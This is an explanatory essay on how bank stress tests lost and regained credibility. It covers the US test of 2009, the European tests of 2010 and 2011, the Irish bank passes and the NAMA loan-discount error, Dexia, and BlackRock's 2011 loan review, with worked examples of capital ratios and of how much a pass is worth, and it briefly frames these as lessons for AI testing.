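# How bank stress tests regained credibility after discredited rounds, and what AI testing can learn

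## What a bank stress test measures and when a pass is believed

A bank stress test projects a bank's losses, income and capital under a bad economic scenario, usually a recession with falling house prices and rising unemployment. Banks run such tests for their own risk management. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, run them on many banks at once, and since the financial crisis of 2007–08 they have often published the results, hoping to calm depositors and investors. The United States largely succeeded at this in 2009, when it tested its 19 largest bank holding companies. The European tests were less successful. Irish banks passed in July 2010, but in November the Irish government asked for an international rescue. Ireland, Spain and the European Central Bank (ECB) then spent several years trying to make a pass believable again. Developers and outside evaluators of AI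 models face a similar task when one of their tests proves faulty.

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left if a deliberately severe scenario came true. It is not a forecast, as the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, which coordinated the 2010 test, explained in *Questions & Answers 2010 EU-wide stress testing exercise*.

### From a balance sheet to a verdict

An invented bank has assets of €1,000 million, of which €200 million is cash and government bonds and €800 million is loans. It owes €940 million to depositors and other lenders. The remaining €60 million belongs to its shareholders and is its core capital, which absorbs losses first. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, describes capital as a source of funding, equal to the difference between what a bank owns and what it owes. It is not cash set aside. When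 a borrower fails to repay, the bank's assets and capital shrink by the same amount. Once the losses exceed the capital, the bank is insolvent.

Supervisors compare capital with risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's assets scaled by their riskiness. If cash and government bonds carry a weight of zero and the loans an average weight of 75%, risk-weighted assets are €600 million, and the capital ratio, core capital divided by risk-weighted assets, is 10%. The ratio is reliable only if the weights are, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* refers to "inherent errors and uncertainties" in assigning them. British banks must therefore also meet a leverage ratio, which compares capital with unweighted exposures.

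In the scenario, a two-year recession, the bank earns €30 million before loan losses and loses 6% of its loan book, or €48 million. To keep the sums simple, risk-weighted assets stay at €600 million throughout. The bank's capital falls to 60 + 30 − 48 = €42 million, a ratio of 7%. The tester's threshold is 6%, or €36 million, so the bank passes by €6 million. If the bank lost 9% of its loan book instead, the losses would be €72 million and its capital would fall to €18 million. It would then have a capital shortfall of €18 million, which is the amount by which its projected capital falls below the threshold.

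The tester chooses the threshold. The 2010 European test set it at a Tier 1 capital ratio of 6%, above the legal minimum of 4%. Tier 1 is a somewhat wider measure than core capital. The committee stressed that a bank that failed was "by no means insolvent".

All of this depends on the starting balance sheet, which the bank recorded before any stress. Banks record losses before a loan fails completely by making provisions, which are amounts deducted in the accounts for expected or incurred loan losses. Each provision lowers both the recorded value of the loans and the bank's capital. The amount is partly a matter of judgement, and a bank that keeps extending a struggling developer's deadline can go on recording the loan as healthy. If our bank should have made €20 million more in provisions than it did, its true starting capital is €40 million.

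| € million | Recorded books, 6% loss | Corrected books, 6% loss | Recorded books, 9% loss | Corrected books, 9% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Income | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Loan losses | 48 | 48 | 72 | 72 |
| Final capital | 42 | 22 | 18 | −2 |
| Final ratio | 7.0% | 3.7% | 3.0% | −0.3% |
| Against the threshold of 36 | 6 above | 14 short | 18 short | 38 short |

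Under the milder scenario, the missing provisions turn a failure into a pass. Under the harsher one, the bank fails, but the test understates its shortfall by the same €20 million. A second bank with identical accounts and honestly valued loans would get the same result. The tester would order both to raise €18 million, and if the recession then arrived, the honest bank would end it exactly at the threshold while the other would have €16 million, a ratio of 2.7%. In a real test the gap could differ from €20 million, since a bank that misjudges its borrowers today may also project too few defaults among them tomorrow, but no choice of scenario removes it. For this reason, the ECB began its 2014 exercise with an asset quality review, an examination of whether a bank's assets are worth their recorded value.

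### How much a pass is worth

An outsider sees only the verdict, and what it is worth depends on how many unsound banks get through. Imagine 1,000 banks of which 100 are unsound, in the sense that they would miss the threshold if someone valued their loans and projected their losses correctly. Every sound bank passes. If 90 of the 100 unsound banks pass as well, there are 990 passes, and the chance that a passed bank is unsound is 90/990, or 9.1%. Before the test it was 10%, so the pass has taught the outsider almost nothing. If only 20 unsound banks get through, the chance is 20/920, or 2.2%. In general, with a share *b* of banks unsound and a share *m* of those slipping through,

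P(unsound | passed) = *bm* / (*bm* + 1 − *b*).

In the better test, 8% of banks fail, and in this example every failed bank is unsound. The other 92% pass and carry a 2.2% risk of being unsound, so the average risk across all banks is still 10%. *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026), a theoretical paper about an adviser whose work others may evaluate, gives the general rule that a rational observer's expected opinion after an evaluation equals the opinion held before it. Agreeing to a test therefore does not improve a bank's standing on average. Good results can improve it only because bad results were possible, so a test that no bank can fail provides no reassurance.

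Outsiders can't judge a stress test by its pass rate. A high pass rate may mean that the test was lenient or that most of the banks were sound. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025), which models American stress testing, suggests that a regulator who keeps part of its method secret may also induce banks to limit their risks beforehand, so that few of them need to fail. Outsiders can, however, observe what later happens to the banks that passed.

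A test can lose much of its credibility when a single bank that passed turns out to be unsound. Suppose observers think the tester is equally likely to be lenient, passing 90% of unsound banks, or strict, passing 10%. A lenient tester is nine times as likely to pass an unsound bank, so when observers learn of one that passed, the odds move from 1:1 to 9:1, and they now think there is a 90% chance that the tester is lenient.

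Discovering that one passed bank was unsound also reduces confidence in the other banks that passed, even though nobody has learned anything new about them. If one bank in ten is unsound and opinion is evenly split on whether the tester is lenient, a passed bank has a 5.3% chance of being unsound before the discovery. Afterwards, the chance for every other passed bank is about 8.4%, close to what it would be if the tester were known to be lenient.

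In this simple set-up, the tester can regain credibility only by failing an unsound bank, and failing one brings the odds back to even. Passing more sound banks doesn't help, because both kinds of tester pass all of them. Real collapses are harder to interpret, because a bank may have been sound when it passed and then faced conditions worse than the test scenario. In that case, its collapse is weaker evidence against the tester than the 90% suggests.

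Testers can also choose results to shape their reputation. Shapiro and Zeng (2020), in *Stress Testing and Bank Lending*, model a regulator that may be lenient and always pass banks, strict and always fail them, or strategic and weigh lost lending against the cost of defaults. The bank does not know which type it faces and revises its view after the first result. In some equilibria the strategic regulator fails a bank that should pass, to look strict and discourage later risk-taking. In others it passes a bank that should fail, to encourage lending. The regulator in the model is trying to influence the tested bank rather than investors, but investors face a similar problem, because a regulator that fails one bank conspicuously may be strict or may only want to look strict.

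### Five things a sceptic may doubt

People may disbelieve a pass because they doubt the data, the loss model, the scenario, the tester's motives, or whether anyone will fill a shortfall. These doubts call for different remedies, and readers can check each of the European exercises below against all five. Bad data, a weak model and a mild scenario all raise the share of unsound banks that pass. People who doubt the tester's motives are unsure which kind of tester is running the test. The fifth doubt concerns what happens after a bank fails the test.

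Supervisors need to check the data first because no later step in the calculation corrects errors in them, as the invented bank shows. If a supervisor relies on the bank's own figures, even an excellent projection may start from the wrong numbers. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing*, which compares the American, European, Irish and Spanish tests, recommends correcting misclassified loans and missing provisions before the stress begins, so that the test measures only the additional capital that a bad scenario would require.

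A loss model converts the scenario into losses in euros. Top-down estimation applies loss rates to whole portfolios, such as the 6% of €800 million in the example. Bottom-up estimation works from individual loans, using each borrower's income, any late payments and the amount the collateral would sell for. Top-down estimation is quick and treats all banks alike, but it will miss a bank whose borrowers are worse than average for their category. Bottom-up estimation can find such borrowers, but it takes far more work and requires access to records that the bank controls. Usage varies, and Shapiro and Zeng, for instance, call a test "bottom-up" when the regulator lets the bank perform it. Who makes the estimate also matters, separately from how detailed it is. In the 2011 European test, the banks themselves estimated their loan impairments, trading losses and capital, according to the Reserve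 Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011).

A stress test's income projections deserve as much suspicion as its loss projections. In the toughest scenario of the 2010 European test, the 91 banks lost about €566 billion, but *EU bank stress tests* (Bank for International Settlements, 2010) reports that their expected operating income almost exactly offset this, and the aggregate Tier 1 ratio fell only from 10.3% to 9.2%. *Stress Testing in Wartime and in Peacetime* (Schuermann, 2016) compares projected profits with projected losses across several tests. In the 2009 American test, profits covered 61% of losses on average, and 16% of banks covered their losses in full. In the 2011 European test, the average was 75%, and 42% of banks had profits that exceeded losses, so the scenario consumed none of their capital. Schuermann argues that a harsh scenario with a modest effect on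 capital is hard to believe and may make a credibility problem worse.

Scenarios attract the most public argument, perhaps more than they deserve. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* measures each growth shock against the country's or region's own record over the previous 30 years. The American shock of 2009 was one standard deviation over two years; the European shocks of 2009, 2010 and 2011 were 1.9, 1.3 and 1.5. Investors believed the American test, the mildest of the four, judging by the next six months, when bank shares rose by 19%, their daily swings shrank, and the cost of insuring against a US government default stayed roughly stable. Other events also move markets over six months, so this is a rough gauge of belief, but it is evidence against the idea that a harsher recession is enough to make a test credible. A scenario's severity where banks are most exposed may matter more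 than its overall severity, since a crash in house prices would do little harm to a bank with few mortgages. Schuermann notes that actual US unemployment exceeded the 2009 stress path within a month of the start, but that the path for house prices, where American banks were most exposed, was suitably severe.

A supervisor may also be reluctant to fail a bank, because doing so could expose its own past lapses in oversight or start a run. Outsiders can seldom tell a compromised test from an incompetent one. Rym Ayadi of the Centre for European Policy Studies left both possibilities open when she called the 2010 tests "either manipulated or very badly done", in *2011 stress tests will struggle for credibility, say experts* (2010). *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank whose report is sometimes honest and sometimes dictated by a political leader, and the firm reading it cannot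 tell which. The sensible response is to discount every favourable report, including the honest ones.

Bringing in an outsider can help make a pass believable, but it isn't always necessary, since the American agencies ran and oversaw the 2009 test themselves. Publishing the details can also help, because investors can then check the work. But secrecy alone proves little about a regulator's motive. Goldstein and Leitner (2018) show that disclosure can destroy banks' opportunities to share risks with one another, so a well-meaning regulator may sometimes withhold results.

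The remaining doubt is whether the government can pay for the shortfalls a test finds. Investors who think it can't have some reason to doubt that its supervisors looked for them. A bank with a published shortfall and no way to fill it is worse off than before the test. In 2009 the US authorities gave banks one month to draw up a plan and six months to raise the capital, and the Treasury committed to supplying whatever they could not raise. Schuermann reports that ten of the 19 banks needed capital and only one, the lender GMAC, had to draw on the government; the other nine relied on new investors and retained earnings. The commitment mattered even for banks that didn't use it because, Schuermann argues, supervisors without such a backstop may avoid setting a harsh scenario or fully translating it into losses. The World Economic Forum's *What can we learn from the success of US bank stress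 tests?* (2015) also uses the link between a government's fiscal capacity and its willingness to disclose to explain why Europe's first test, which published no results for individual banks, was so widely disbelieved.

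## The European tests of 2010 and 2011 that passed failing banks

Europe's second test, in July 2010, did publish results for individual banks. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) covered 91 banks in 20 countries, which together held 65% of the EU's banking assets. CEBS tested whether each bank would still have a Tier 1 capital ratio of at least 6% at the end of 2011 if Europe slid back into recession. Seven banks would have fallen short, by a total of €3.5 billion. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) reported that the 91 banks together had about €388 billion more capital than the threshold required.

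All seven failures came from the 65 smaller, mostly domestic banks. None of the 26 large cross-border groups ended below 7.4%. A currency strategist in New York complained that "everybody's getting A's", as The Irish Times reported in *Bank of Ireland and AIB pass European stress tests*. Shares in Bank of Ireland and AIB still each rose by more than 3% after the results, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*.

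CEBS coordinated the 2010 test, but national supervisors were responsible for carrying it out. Most of the large groups ran the scenario through their own internal models, while supervisors generally used simpler calculations for the smaller banks, with loss parameters from the ECB. The national authorities then challenged the figures and sent them to CEBS, which compared them across countries and held a meeting where supervisors reviewed one another's parameters. CEBS describes many such checks on models and results, but no new examination of the loans themselves. Neither this test nor the 2011 test included a government default, although CEBS did mark down the government bonds that banks held for trading.

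### Two Irish passes

Two Irish banks, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland, took part in the 2010 test, and both passed. AIB's *CEBS Stress Test* (2010) and Bank of Ireland's *CEBS Stress Test Results* (2010) report their results.

| | AIB | Bank of Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 ratio, end of 2009 | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| End of 2011, adverse scenario | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| End of 2011, with the added shock to government bonds | 6.5% | 7.1% |
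| Surplus over the 6% threshold | €352 million | €933 million |

AIB's capital ratio rose in the adverse scenario, before the bond shock, although a two-year recession would normally lower it. The bank's own figures partly explain the rise. AIB started with €8.5 billion of Tier 1 capital, and in the scenario it earned €0.9 billion and lost €9.8 billion, which would have left roughly minus €0.4 billion. It reported €5.3 billion at the end, so about €5.7 billion must have come from elsewhere. Its risk-weighted assets also fell from €121.6 billion to €73.8 billion, which raised the ratio.

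Tax relief and other adjustments may account for part of the €5.7 billion, but most of it was probably money that AIB had not yet raised. CEBS let banks count capital raisings and asset sales announced before 1 July. Bank of Ireland had already raised its money, but RTÉ reported that AIB's pass assumed the bank would complete a €7.4 billion capital plan by the end of the year, and that the government might have to step in if it did not. The plan relied on selling assets and issuing shares "underwritten by the Irish government", according to a July statement in the Central Bank of Ireland's *Press Releases July-December 2010* (2010). AIB's pass therefore depended partly on the Irish state's ability to pay, and four months later the state itself asked for a rescue.

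### How the Central Bank estimated the losses

The €7.4 billion came from an earlier Irish test, as did the error that invalidated AIB's pass. During the boom, Irish banks had lent heavily to property developers. In 2009 the government set up the National Asset Management Agency (NAMA) to buy the largest of these loans, paying with government-backed bonds worth less than the loans' face value. The discount on each purchase became an immediate loss for the bank.

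Nobody knew how large the discounts would be. In September 2009 the finance minister estimated 30%, and the listed banks told investors to expect smaller discounts, according to evidence given to the Oireachtas (2011), the Irish parliament. European Commission rules required NAMA to value the loans one by one, so it bought them in batches, beginning with the biggest borrowers. It bought AIB's first batch at a discount of 43%, later corrected to 42% (NAMA, 2010), and Bank of Ireland's at 35%.

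The Central Bank of Ireland could not wait for the rest of the loans to move. Once the first ones did, the banks would have to record losses and would need new capital, so in March 2010 the Central Bank had to say how much capital they needed. It applied each bank's discount on the first batch to all the developer loans that the bank was due to sell, as Governor Patrick Honohan later explained in *Recapitalisation of Failed Banks* (2012). AIB's first batch was €3.29 billion, about 14% of its total, according to NAMA figures.

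The banks protested that this was too harsh because they expected the biggest loans to be the worst. The Central Bank promised to review the requirement on 30 June and relax it if later discounts turned out lower. But NAMA had assured the Central Bank that there was no basis for thinking the first batch was unrepresentative.

The Central Bank estimated losses top-down on the loans that NAMA would not buy. It divided them into 12 categories and gave each bank a loss rate for each one, drawing on its own credit specialists and on rating agencies' published figures. In the stress case, the rates included 60% for Irish property development loans and 5% for Irish mortgages, according to the Central Bank and Financial Regulator's *Prudential Capital Assessment Review* (2010). These rates did not depend on any economic scenario, and they were well above the banks' own estimates, which the banks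 defended strongly. The Central Bank also had the banks run a recession scenario, but it produced smaller losses and so did not determine the result.

Each bank had to hold core capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets after expected losses up to the end of 2012, and 4% after stressed losses. AIB needed €7.4 billion of new equity and Bank of Ireland €2.66 billion. The shortfall across all the institutions that the government had guaranteed was almost €31 billion, which according to Honohan was the largest that the Irish authorities announced between 2008 and 2012. The supervisor was not hiding losses, at least not in any obvious way.

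Three weeks later Matthew Elderfield, the head of financial regulation, told a business audience in *The Future of Financial Regulation* (2010) that there would be no "second act" in recapitalising the banks. He said markets now had certainty about the most the crisis could cost the public finances.

### The second act

The later discounts were higher. The table gives NAMA's published figures for the second batch, figures from the parliamentary evidence for all purchases up to the end of 2010, and figures from NAMA's *Loan Acquisition* for all purchases up to the end of 2011.

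| | First batch | Second batch | All loans to end of 2010 | All loans to end of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIB | 42% | 48.5% | 54% | 56% |
| Bank of Ireland | 35% | 37.8% | 42% | 43% |

The cumulative figures understate how bad the later loans were, because they include the early ones. By the end of 2011 NAMA had paid €9.0 billion for €20.4 billion of AIB's loans. Excluding the first two batches, it had paid €5.7 billion for €14.4 billion of loans, a discount of about 60%.

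AIB originally had about €23 billion of loans to sell, so each extra percentage point of discount cost it about €230 million. A rise of 13 points would cost €3 billion, the amount the Central Bank told AIB to find on 30 September 2010, on top of the March requirement. In a statement reprinted by ForexLive (2010), the Central Bank attributed the increase to the higher discounts and left the loss estimates for all other loans unchanged. Bank of Ireland needed nothing more because its buffer was large enough.

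AIB was a small part of that day's news. Anglo Irish Bank, a property lender which the state had nationalised in 2009, might need over €12 billion more than the authorities had allowed for in March, and the building society Irish Nationwide might need almost €3 billion more. CEBS had tested neither, so its test left out the worst bank in the country. It chose banks in descending order of size until it had covered half of each national market, and in Ireland AIB and Bank of Ireland were enough to reach that share.

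In November the government applied to the EU and the IMF for a rescue, and in December it put €3.7 billion into AIB and took effective control. Mail & Guardian reported on 29 November that analysts were re-examining the July figures. One was obviously uncomfortable about the 6.5% and 7.1% results. Another defended the test because it had made banks publish their government bond holdings, which he found useful regardless of how reliable the verdicts were.

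Honohan lists three causes that observers have offered for the surge in Irish borrowing costs: the September losses, the growing emergency loans from the Central Bank to the banks, and a Franco-German agreement at Deauville on 18 October that investors in rescued governments' debt should bear losses. Irish borrowing costs fell relative to those of safer governments in the days after the September announcement and began to rise again only after Deauville, so it would be wrong to say that the mistaken discounts brought down the Irish state. The damage to the test is easier to establish, because AIB had passed in July with €352 million to spare, and ten weeks later its own supervisor said it was €3 billion short of the capital plan on which the pass relied.

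### Had Ireland stressed its banks hard enough?

Honohan's defence is that the Irish banks faced a tougher test than CEBS required. The CEBS rules set minimum loss rates for developer loans, and Ireland replaced them with the higher losses implied by NAMA's first discounts. He says the early revision "resulted simply from the time-consuming nature of the NAMA valuation procedures". A week before the July results, ForexLive had already reported him saying that the earlier Irish test of loan losses was more severe than the European one, and the Central Bank repeated the claim when the results came out.

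The claim seems to be true, and it counts against the suspicion that the Irish authorities chose the most lenient method available. If Ireland had used the CEBS minimum, AIB would have passed by more, and the embarrassment in September would have been greater.

The estimate was stricter than the minimum, but it was still wrong. A discount about one and a half percentage points higher on AIB's developer loans would have used up its €352 million surplus, and the discount on the next batch was more than six points higher. AIB's pass therefore depended on a figure that the Central Bank had taken from a seventh of the loans, which NAMA had selected by size. An equally large random sample might have given a better estimate, and would at least have let the Central Bank calculate its likely error.

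The missing €3 billion also had little to do with the economy. NAMA valued property at November 2009 prices regardless of when it bought the loan, so a further fall in prices during 2010 should not have raised the discounts. The losses already existed when CEBS ran its test, so a harsher scenario would not have corrected the error, as with the invented bank in the previous section.

It is still unclear why the later loans were worse. Honohan finds it "somewhat puzzling", since they were generally smaller and he would have expected smaller loans to have lower losses. The banks expected the same, as did anyone who relied on the planned June review to lower the requirement. The mistake was reasonable in March, and Honohan says the pattern became clear only in August. But readers of the July results could not see how much depended on the later loans having lower losses.

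### Why not ask for too much capital?

When an estimate is uncertain, a regulator can demand more capital than the bank is likely to need. Honohan favours this in principle but says that Ireland could not afford it. Private investors would not have supplied the money, so most of it would have come from the state. The state could not pass the losses to depositors or most bondholders instead, because it had guaranteed them in September 2008, and its own finances were deteriorating as tax revenue from the boom disappeared. Demanding enough capital to cover any eventuality would have put every bank into majority state ownership, perhaps needlessly, and pushed Ireland into an IMF programme immediately. The Central Bank therefore chose what Honohan later called a "just enough" approach, knowing that it might have to require more capital later.

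Ireland entered a programme eight months later anyway, but this doesn't refute him. In March nobody could be sure it would, and a government that can still borrow from markets has good reason not to give up that access over losses that may never occur.

His argument is stronger against covering every eventuality than against covering this one. In its first-batch announcement, NAMA said it expected to buy €81 billion of loans from the five institutions. Allowing for discounts ten points higher would have added about €8 billion to a bill of almost €31 billion. That is a lot of money for a state in trouble, perhaps too much, but it is a limited sum and would have covered most of what went wrong at AIB.

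The Central Bank could also have told people how uncertain the figure was. Honohan concedes that publishing more detail on the other loans might have helped the market to see this, and he complains that investors overlooked the possibility of higher discounts on later batches. But the head of financial regulation had told investors that the outer limit of the cost was known, which partly excuses them. Publishing a range would have cost the state nothing directly, although it might have frightened the lenders on whom the state depended. The Central Bank had more freedom over what it said than over how much capital it could demand, and the September revision damaged its reputation so much because it had promised that the figure would not be revised again.

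### A new authority repeats the exercise

The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced CEBS in January 2011 and published the results of its first stress test on 15 July. Banks now had to keep a core capital ratio of at least 5%, and core capital excluded some of the weaker instruments that Tier 1 had allowed. Both tests assumed that balance sheets stayed the same size, but CEBS had let banks count asset sales they had announced on their own initiative, while the EBA made exceptions only for restructuring that the authorities had already required. The EBA also assumed a somewhat deeper recession. It sent some early submissions back for correction and published around 3,000 figures for each bank, far more than CEBS had.

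Eight of the 90 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Five were Spanish, two Greek and one Austrian. As in 2010, none was a large cross-border group.

The small number of failures is a little misleading. On their balance sheets at the end of 2010, 20 banks would have failed, with a shortfall of €26.8 billion. Banks then raised about €50 billion in the first four months of 2011, partly to prepare for the test, and the EBA counted that capital. Supervisors should be pleased with that, but it meant that much of the test's effect came before the results were published, and outsiders again had to interpret a very high pass rate.

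The extreme case is AIB, whose core capital ratio at the end of the adverse scenario would have been −2.8% without the measures taken in 2011. With them, the European Banking Authority (EBA) reported, it was 10.0%, twice the threshold. By then a new Irish test, for which outside consultants estimated the losses, had set much larger capital requirements, and the EU-IMF programme had made the money available. Bank of Ireland passed with 7.1%, or €1.3 billion more than it needed (Bank of Ireland, 2011). The evidence behind these two passes, which the EBA had not gathered, was probably the best for any pass in July 2011.

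### Dexia

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that specialised in lending to local governments, passed with a core capital ratio of 10.4% in the adverse scenario, among the better results for a large bank. By 10 October, less than three months later, it was being broken up. Belgium agreed to buy its Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg offered to guarantee up to €90 billion of borrowing by what was left.

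Dexia's immediate trouble was funding. It had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term debt, which lenders stopped renewing during the summer. A bank can run out of cash while it still has plenty of capital on paper, and the EBA, like CEBS before it, was testing capital. Arguably, then, the test assessed Dexia's capital correctly and the bank failed for a different reason.

Dexia's later losses suggest that its 10.4% result in the July 2011 test was a poor guide to how much the bank could lose. Dexia lost €11.6 billion in 2011, and Belgium and France had to give it another €5.5 billion of capital at the end of 2012. This doesn't prove that its books were wrong in July, because some of the loss came from the break-up itself and some from Greek government bonds. The errors on Dexia and AIB were also different, since a closer look at the loans would have caught AIB's missing €3 billion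 but would not have revealed that Dexia's lenders were about to withdraw their funding.

### Why the new authority was not believed

The July results were in doubt before Dexia failed. On 27 August Christine Lagarde, the new head of the IMF, said that European banks needed urgent recapitalisation. In October the EBA told large banks to reach a core capital ratio of 9%, after valuing their government bonds at market prices. In December it put the combined shortfall at about €115 billion, having announced a shortfall of only €2.5 billion in July. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later one used a higher threshold and a different calculation. The euro crisis had also worsened sharply over the summer, and no stress test could have kept investors calm through all of it.

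I think the more basic difficulty was that the EBA was a new coordinator running mostly the same process. Banks still projected their own losses, and national supervisors still checked them. These were the same supervisors who had approved the 2010 results, and their heads made up the EBA's main decision-making board. The EBA could question a figure that looked out of line with other banks' figures, but it could not inspect the bank's loan files to check it. If every bank in a country was overvaluing the same sort of loan, comparing them would show nothing unusual.

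The EBA could not publish a bank's results without the bank's consent. Helaba, a German public-sector bank, disagreed with the EBA about which of its instruments counted as core capital, and withdrew its consent two days before the release. The EBA therefore published results for 90 banks instead of 91.

Publishing 3,000 figures per bank was an improvement, because analysts could apply their own loss estimates to a bank's government bonds and judge whether it would survive. The figures were much less useful for checking property loans that the bank had recorded as healthy, since the published total was the same whether borrowers were paying or the bank had quietly given them another year. Outsiders had to trust whoever had last examined the loans, which in most countries was still the bank or its national supervisor. Spain's Bankia group, which held a great many property loans, also passed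 in July 2011 and needed a rescue ten months later.

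## Ireland 2011: outside consultants estimate the loan losses

Ireland's Central Bank set a capital requirement for AIB in March 2010 and had to raise it before the country asked for a rescue that November. Another estimate from the Central Bank, however careful, would have been hard to believe. In the rescue agreement, the European Commission, the ECB and the IMF gave the Central Bank until 31 March 2011 to run a new stress test, hire an internationally recognised consulting firm to examine the banks' data and loans from the bottom up, and hire a second firm to oversee the first.

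The Central Bank called the exercise the Financial Measures Programme and published the results in *The Financial Measures Programme Report* (2011). The exercise covered AIB, Bank of Ireland, the building society EBS, and Irish Life & Permanent, a mortgage lender with a life insurance business. The four lenders had about €274 billion of loans, and the Central Bank concluded that they needed another €24.0 billion of capital. The rescue agreement set aside up to €35 billion for bank capital, so the Central Bank could announce a large shortfall knowing that the state could fill it.

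### Who did what

BlackRock Solutions, part of the American asset manager BlackRock, estimated the loan losses. It used the banks' loan records and interviewed their managers, but did not see the banks' own loss estimates, so that these could not bias its work. BlackRock still relied on the banks' data, which accountants checked: Deloitte at AIB and EBS, Ernst & Young at Bank of Ireland, and Mazars at Irish Life & Permanent. Two Irish law firms, Arthur Cox and Matheson Ormsby Prentice, looked for legal problems that might stop the banks from seizing collateral.

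The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) questioned BlackRock's methods and results on the Central Bank's behalf. It also helped to manage the programme and advised on the stress test. BCG had no stake in BlackRock's model, but it was less independent than an auditor who arrives afterwards, because it was assessing part of a project that it was helping to finish on time.

The Central Bank kept control of the stress test itself. The banks projected their income and costs, and the Central Bank sent back projections that looked too optimistic. It then replaced the banks' loan-loss estimates with its own, which it derived from BlackRock's. Supervisors from the French and Italian central banks commented on the method but did not see the final results, for confidentiality reasons, so they could vouch for the procedure but not the €24.0 billion figure.

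The Central Bank agreed the scenario with the rescue lenders and kept it close to the one the EBA was preparing for its July test. In it, house prices fell by a third over two years, unemployment rose to almost 16%, and the economy shrank by 1.6% in 2011 before growing slightly. The test was tougher than the EBA's largely because of how BlackRock converted the scenario into losses and how much capital the Central Bank required.

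### How BlackRock estimated mortgage losses

Mortgages made up €141 billion of the loans. BlackRock and the banks disagreed about why borrowers stop paying. The banks put most weight on employment, so their projected losses eased as people found work again. BlackRock put more weight on the loan-to-value ratio, the loan as a percentage of the property's value. When the ratio exceeds 100%, the borrower is in negative equity and could not repay the full loan by selling the property.

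Suppose a couple owes €300,000 on a house that is now worth €200,000. The banks assumed that if both kept their jobs, they would probably go on paying and the bank would lose nothing. BlackRock assumed that some such couples would default even if both kept their jobs. If repossessing and selling the house costs €20,000, the bank recovers €180,000 and the couple still owes €120,000. BlackRock assumed that banks would recover little of this remaining debt.

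Honohan explains the calculation in a footnote to his 2012 speech. BlackRock used 24 months of records for a sample of Irish loans to estimate how likely a loan was to be at least 90 days overdue. The estimate depended on the loan's age, its loan-to-value ratio, the borrower's interest payments relative to initial income, and the state of the economy. BlackRock then assumed that a fixed share of overdue loans would default each month. It projected overdue loans and defaults over a couple of decades, using the scenario's path for house prices.

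BlackRock took the monthly share from British data because Ireland lacked data on repossessions, and it assumed that Irish lenders would eventually repossess homes as often as British lenders did. This assumption had a large effect on the estimated losses. If ten in every hundred couples like the one above lost their homes, the bank would lose €1.2 million of the €30 million it had lent them, or 4%, and if 20 did, it would lose 8%.

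BlackRock tested its models on loans and periods that it had not used to build them, and the models performed well. This is good evidence for the part of the model that predicts late payments. It provides little evidence about the repossession rate, because there was no Irish record to compare that rate with.

In earlier recessions Irish banks had repossessed fewer homes and lost less money than banks elsewhere, but the Central Bank deliberately disregarded this record. Lenders had been giving struggling borrowers more time, and nobody knew whether this would prevent losses or only postpone them. BlackRock assumed that leniency towards borrowers deep in negative equity would make losses slightly worse, because the banks would take longer to recover their money and the houses would fall into disrepair. The banks assumed that many of these borrowers would recover financially. Both assumptions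 were reasonable in early 2011, and the choice between them changed the estimated losses by billions of euros.

BlackRock's method put stressed losses on the four banks' Irish mortgages at 9.2% over three years. For Bank of Ireland the figure was 7.2%, compared with the 5.6% the Central Bank had used in March 2010. Over the full life of the loans, the four banks' stressed losses were 16.7% on all Irish mortgages and 26.2% on buy-to-let ones. The figure for their British mortgages was only 1.4%.

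BlackRock also had people drive past a sample of houses to check whether official price indices gave realistic values. The indices did so for properties worth up to €400,000.

### Re-underwriting the large loans

Credit experts reassessed each of the largest business loans from scratch, using the loan files, a process BlackRock called re-underwriting. Each expert filled in a form, starting with the borrower's recent earnings and using them to estimate the cash the business could generate year after year. The expert then worked out how much debt the business could carry, what the collateral would sell for, and how much each class of lender would get back. If a company owed €60 million and the expert thought its lenders would recover €45 million, the form showed a loss of €15 million, whatever grade the bank had given the loan.

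The experts re-underwrote 75% by value of both the corporate and the commercial property loans over €50 million, but these loans were a much smaller share of the whole. In commercial property, the loan-by-loan analysis of larger loans covered only about a fifth of the €40.4 billion portfolio, although the experts also reviewed 200 other property loans.

BlackRock then estimated losses on the loans whose files nobody had opened. For corporate loans, it compared the experts' grades with the banks' and marked down the banks' grades on all the remaining loans. For commercial property, it projected each building's rent and value over 25 years and checked whether the rent would cover the debt payments and the value would cover the loan. It assumed a bank would take a year to sell the property after a default.

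The property model needed current rents, valuations and details of who else had a claim on the building. The banks usually had these only on paper, and some were missing or wrong. Where an essential figure was missing, BlackRock gave the loan the same loss rate as similar loans that it could model. This could understate the losses, because a bank with no current rent figures for a building may have been neglecting a bad loan.

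The experts had chosen the largest loans and those in most trouble. Looking at the most troubled loans first should make a loss estimate too high, if anything. Choosing by size is riskier, because the Central Bank had made its €3 billion mistake at AIB by assuming that NAMA's largest loans were no better than the rest. BlackRock did not have to cover the remaining loans that AIB and Bank of Ireland were due to sell to NAMA. The Central Bank estimated losses on these from the discounts on NAMA's purchases during 2010, which averaged about 60%, instead of the lower discounts on the first batch.

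BlackRock estimated losses on loans to smaller businesses by combining three years of the banks' records of credit rating changes with a sample of loan files. Many of these businesses had also invested in commercial property that was now in trouble. For most consumer lending, BlackRock estimated losses top-down, mainly from the unemployment rate.

### What the checks found

The accountants checked the loan data supplied by the banks against the banks' accounts. The totals matched to within 0.02%, or about €55 million on €274 billion of loans. The reviews of computer systems and credit monitoring found no material faults, although AIB's systems were scattered and Bank of Ireland's were fragmented. The accountants also checked individual records against the banks' systems and found errors, some of them in fields that did not affect losses, but no pattern across banks or portfolios.

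The 0.02% figure could not show what the loans were worth, because the accountants compared gross loans, before provisions. A €10 million loan to a developer who would never repay counted as €10 million in both the data and the accounts. The comparison did make it unlikely that the banks had left out loans or invented them.

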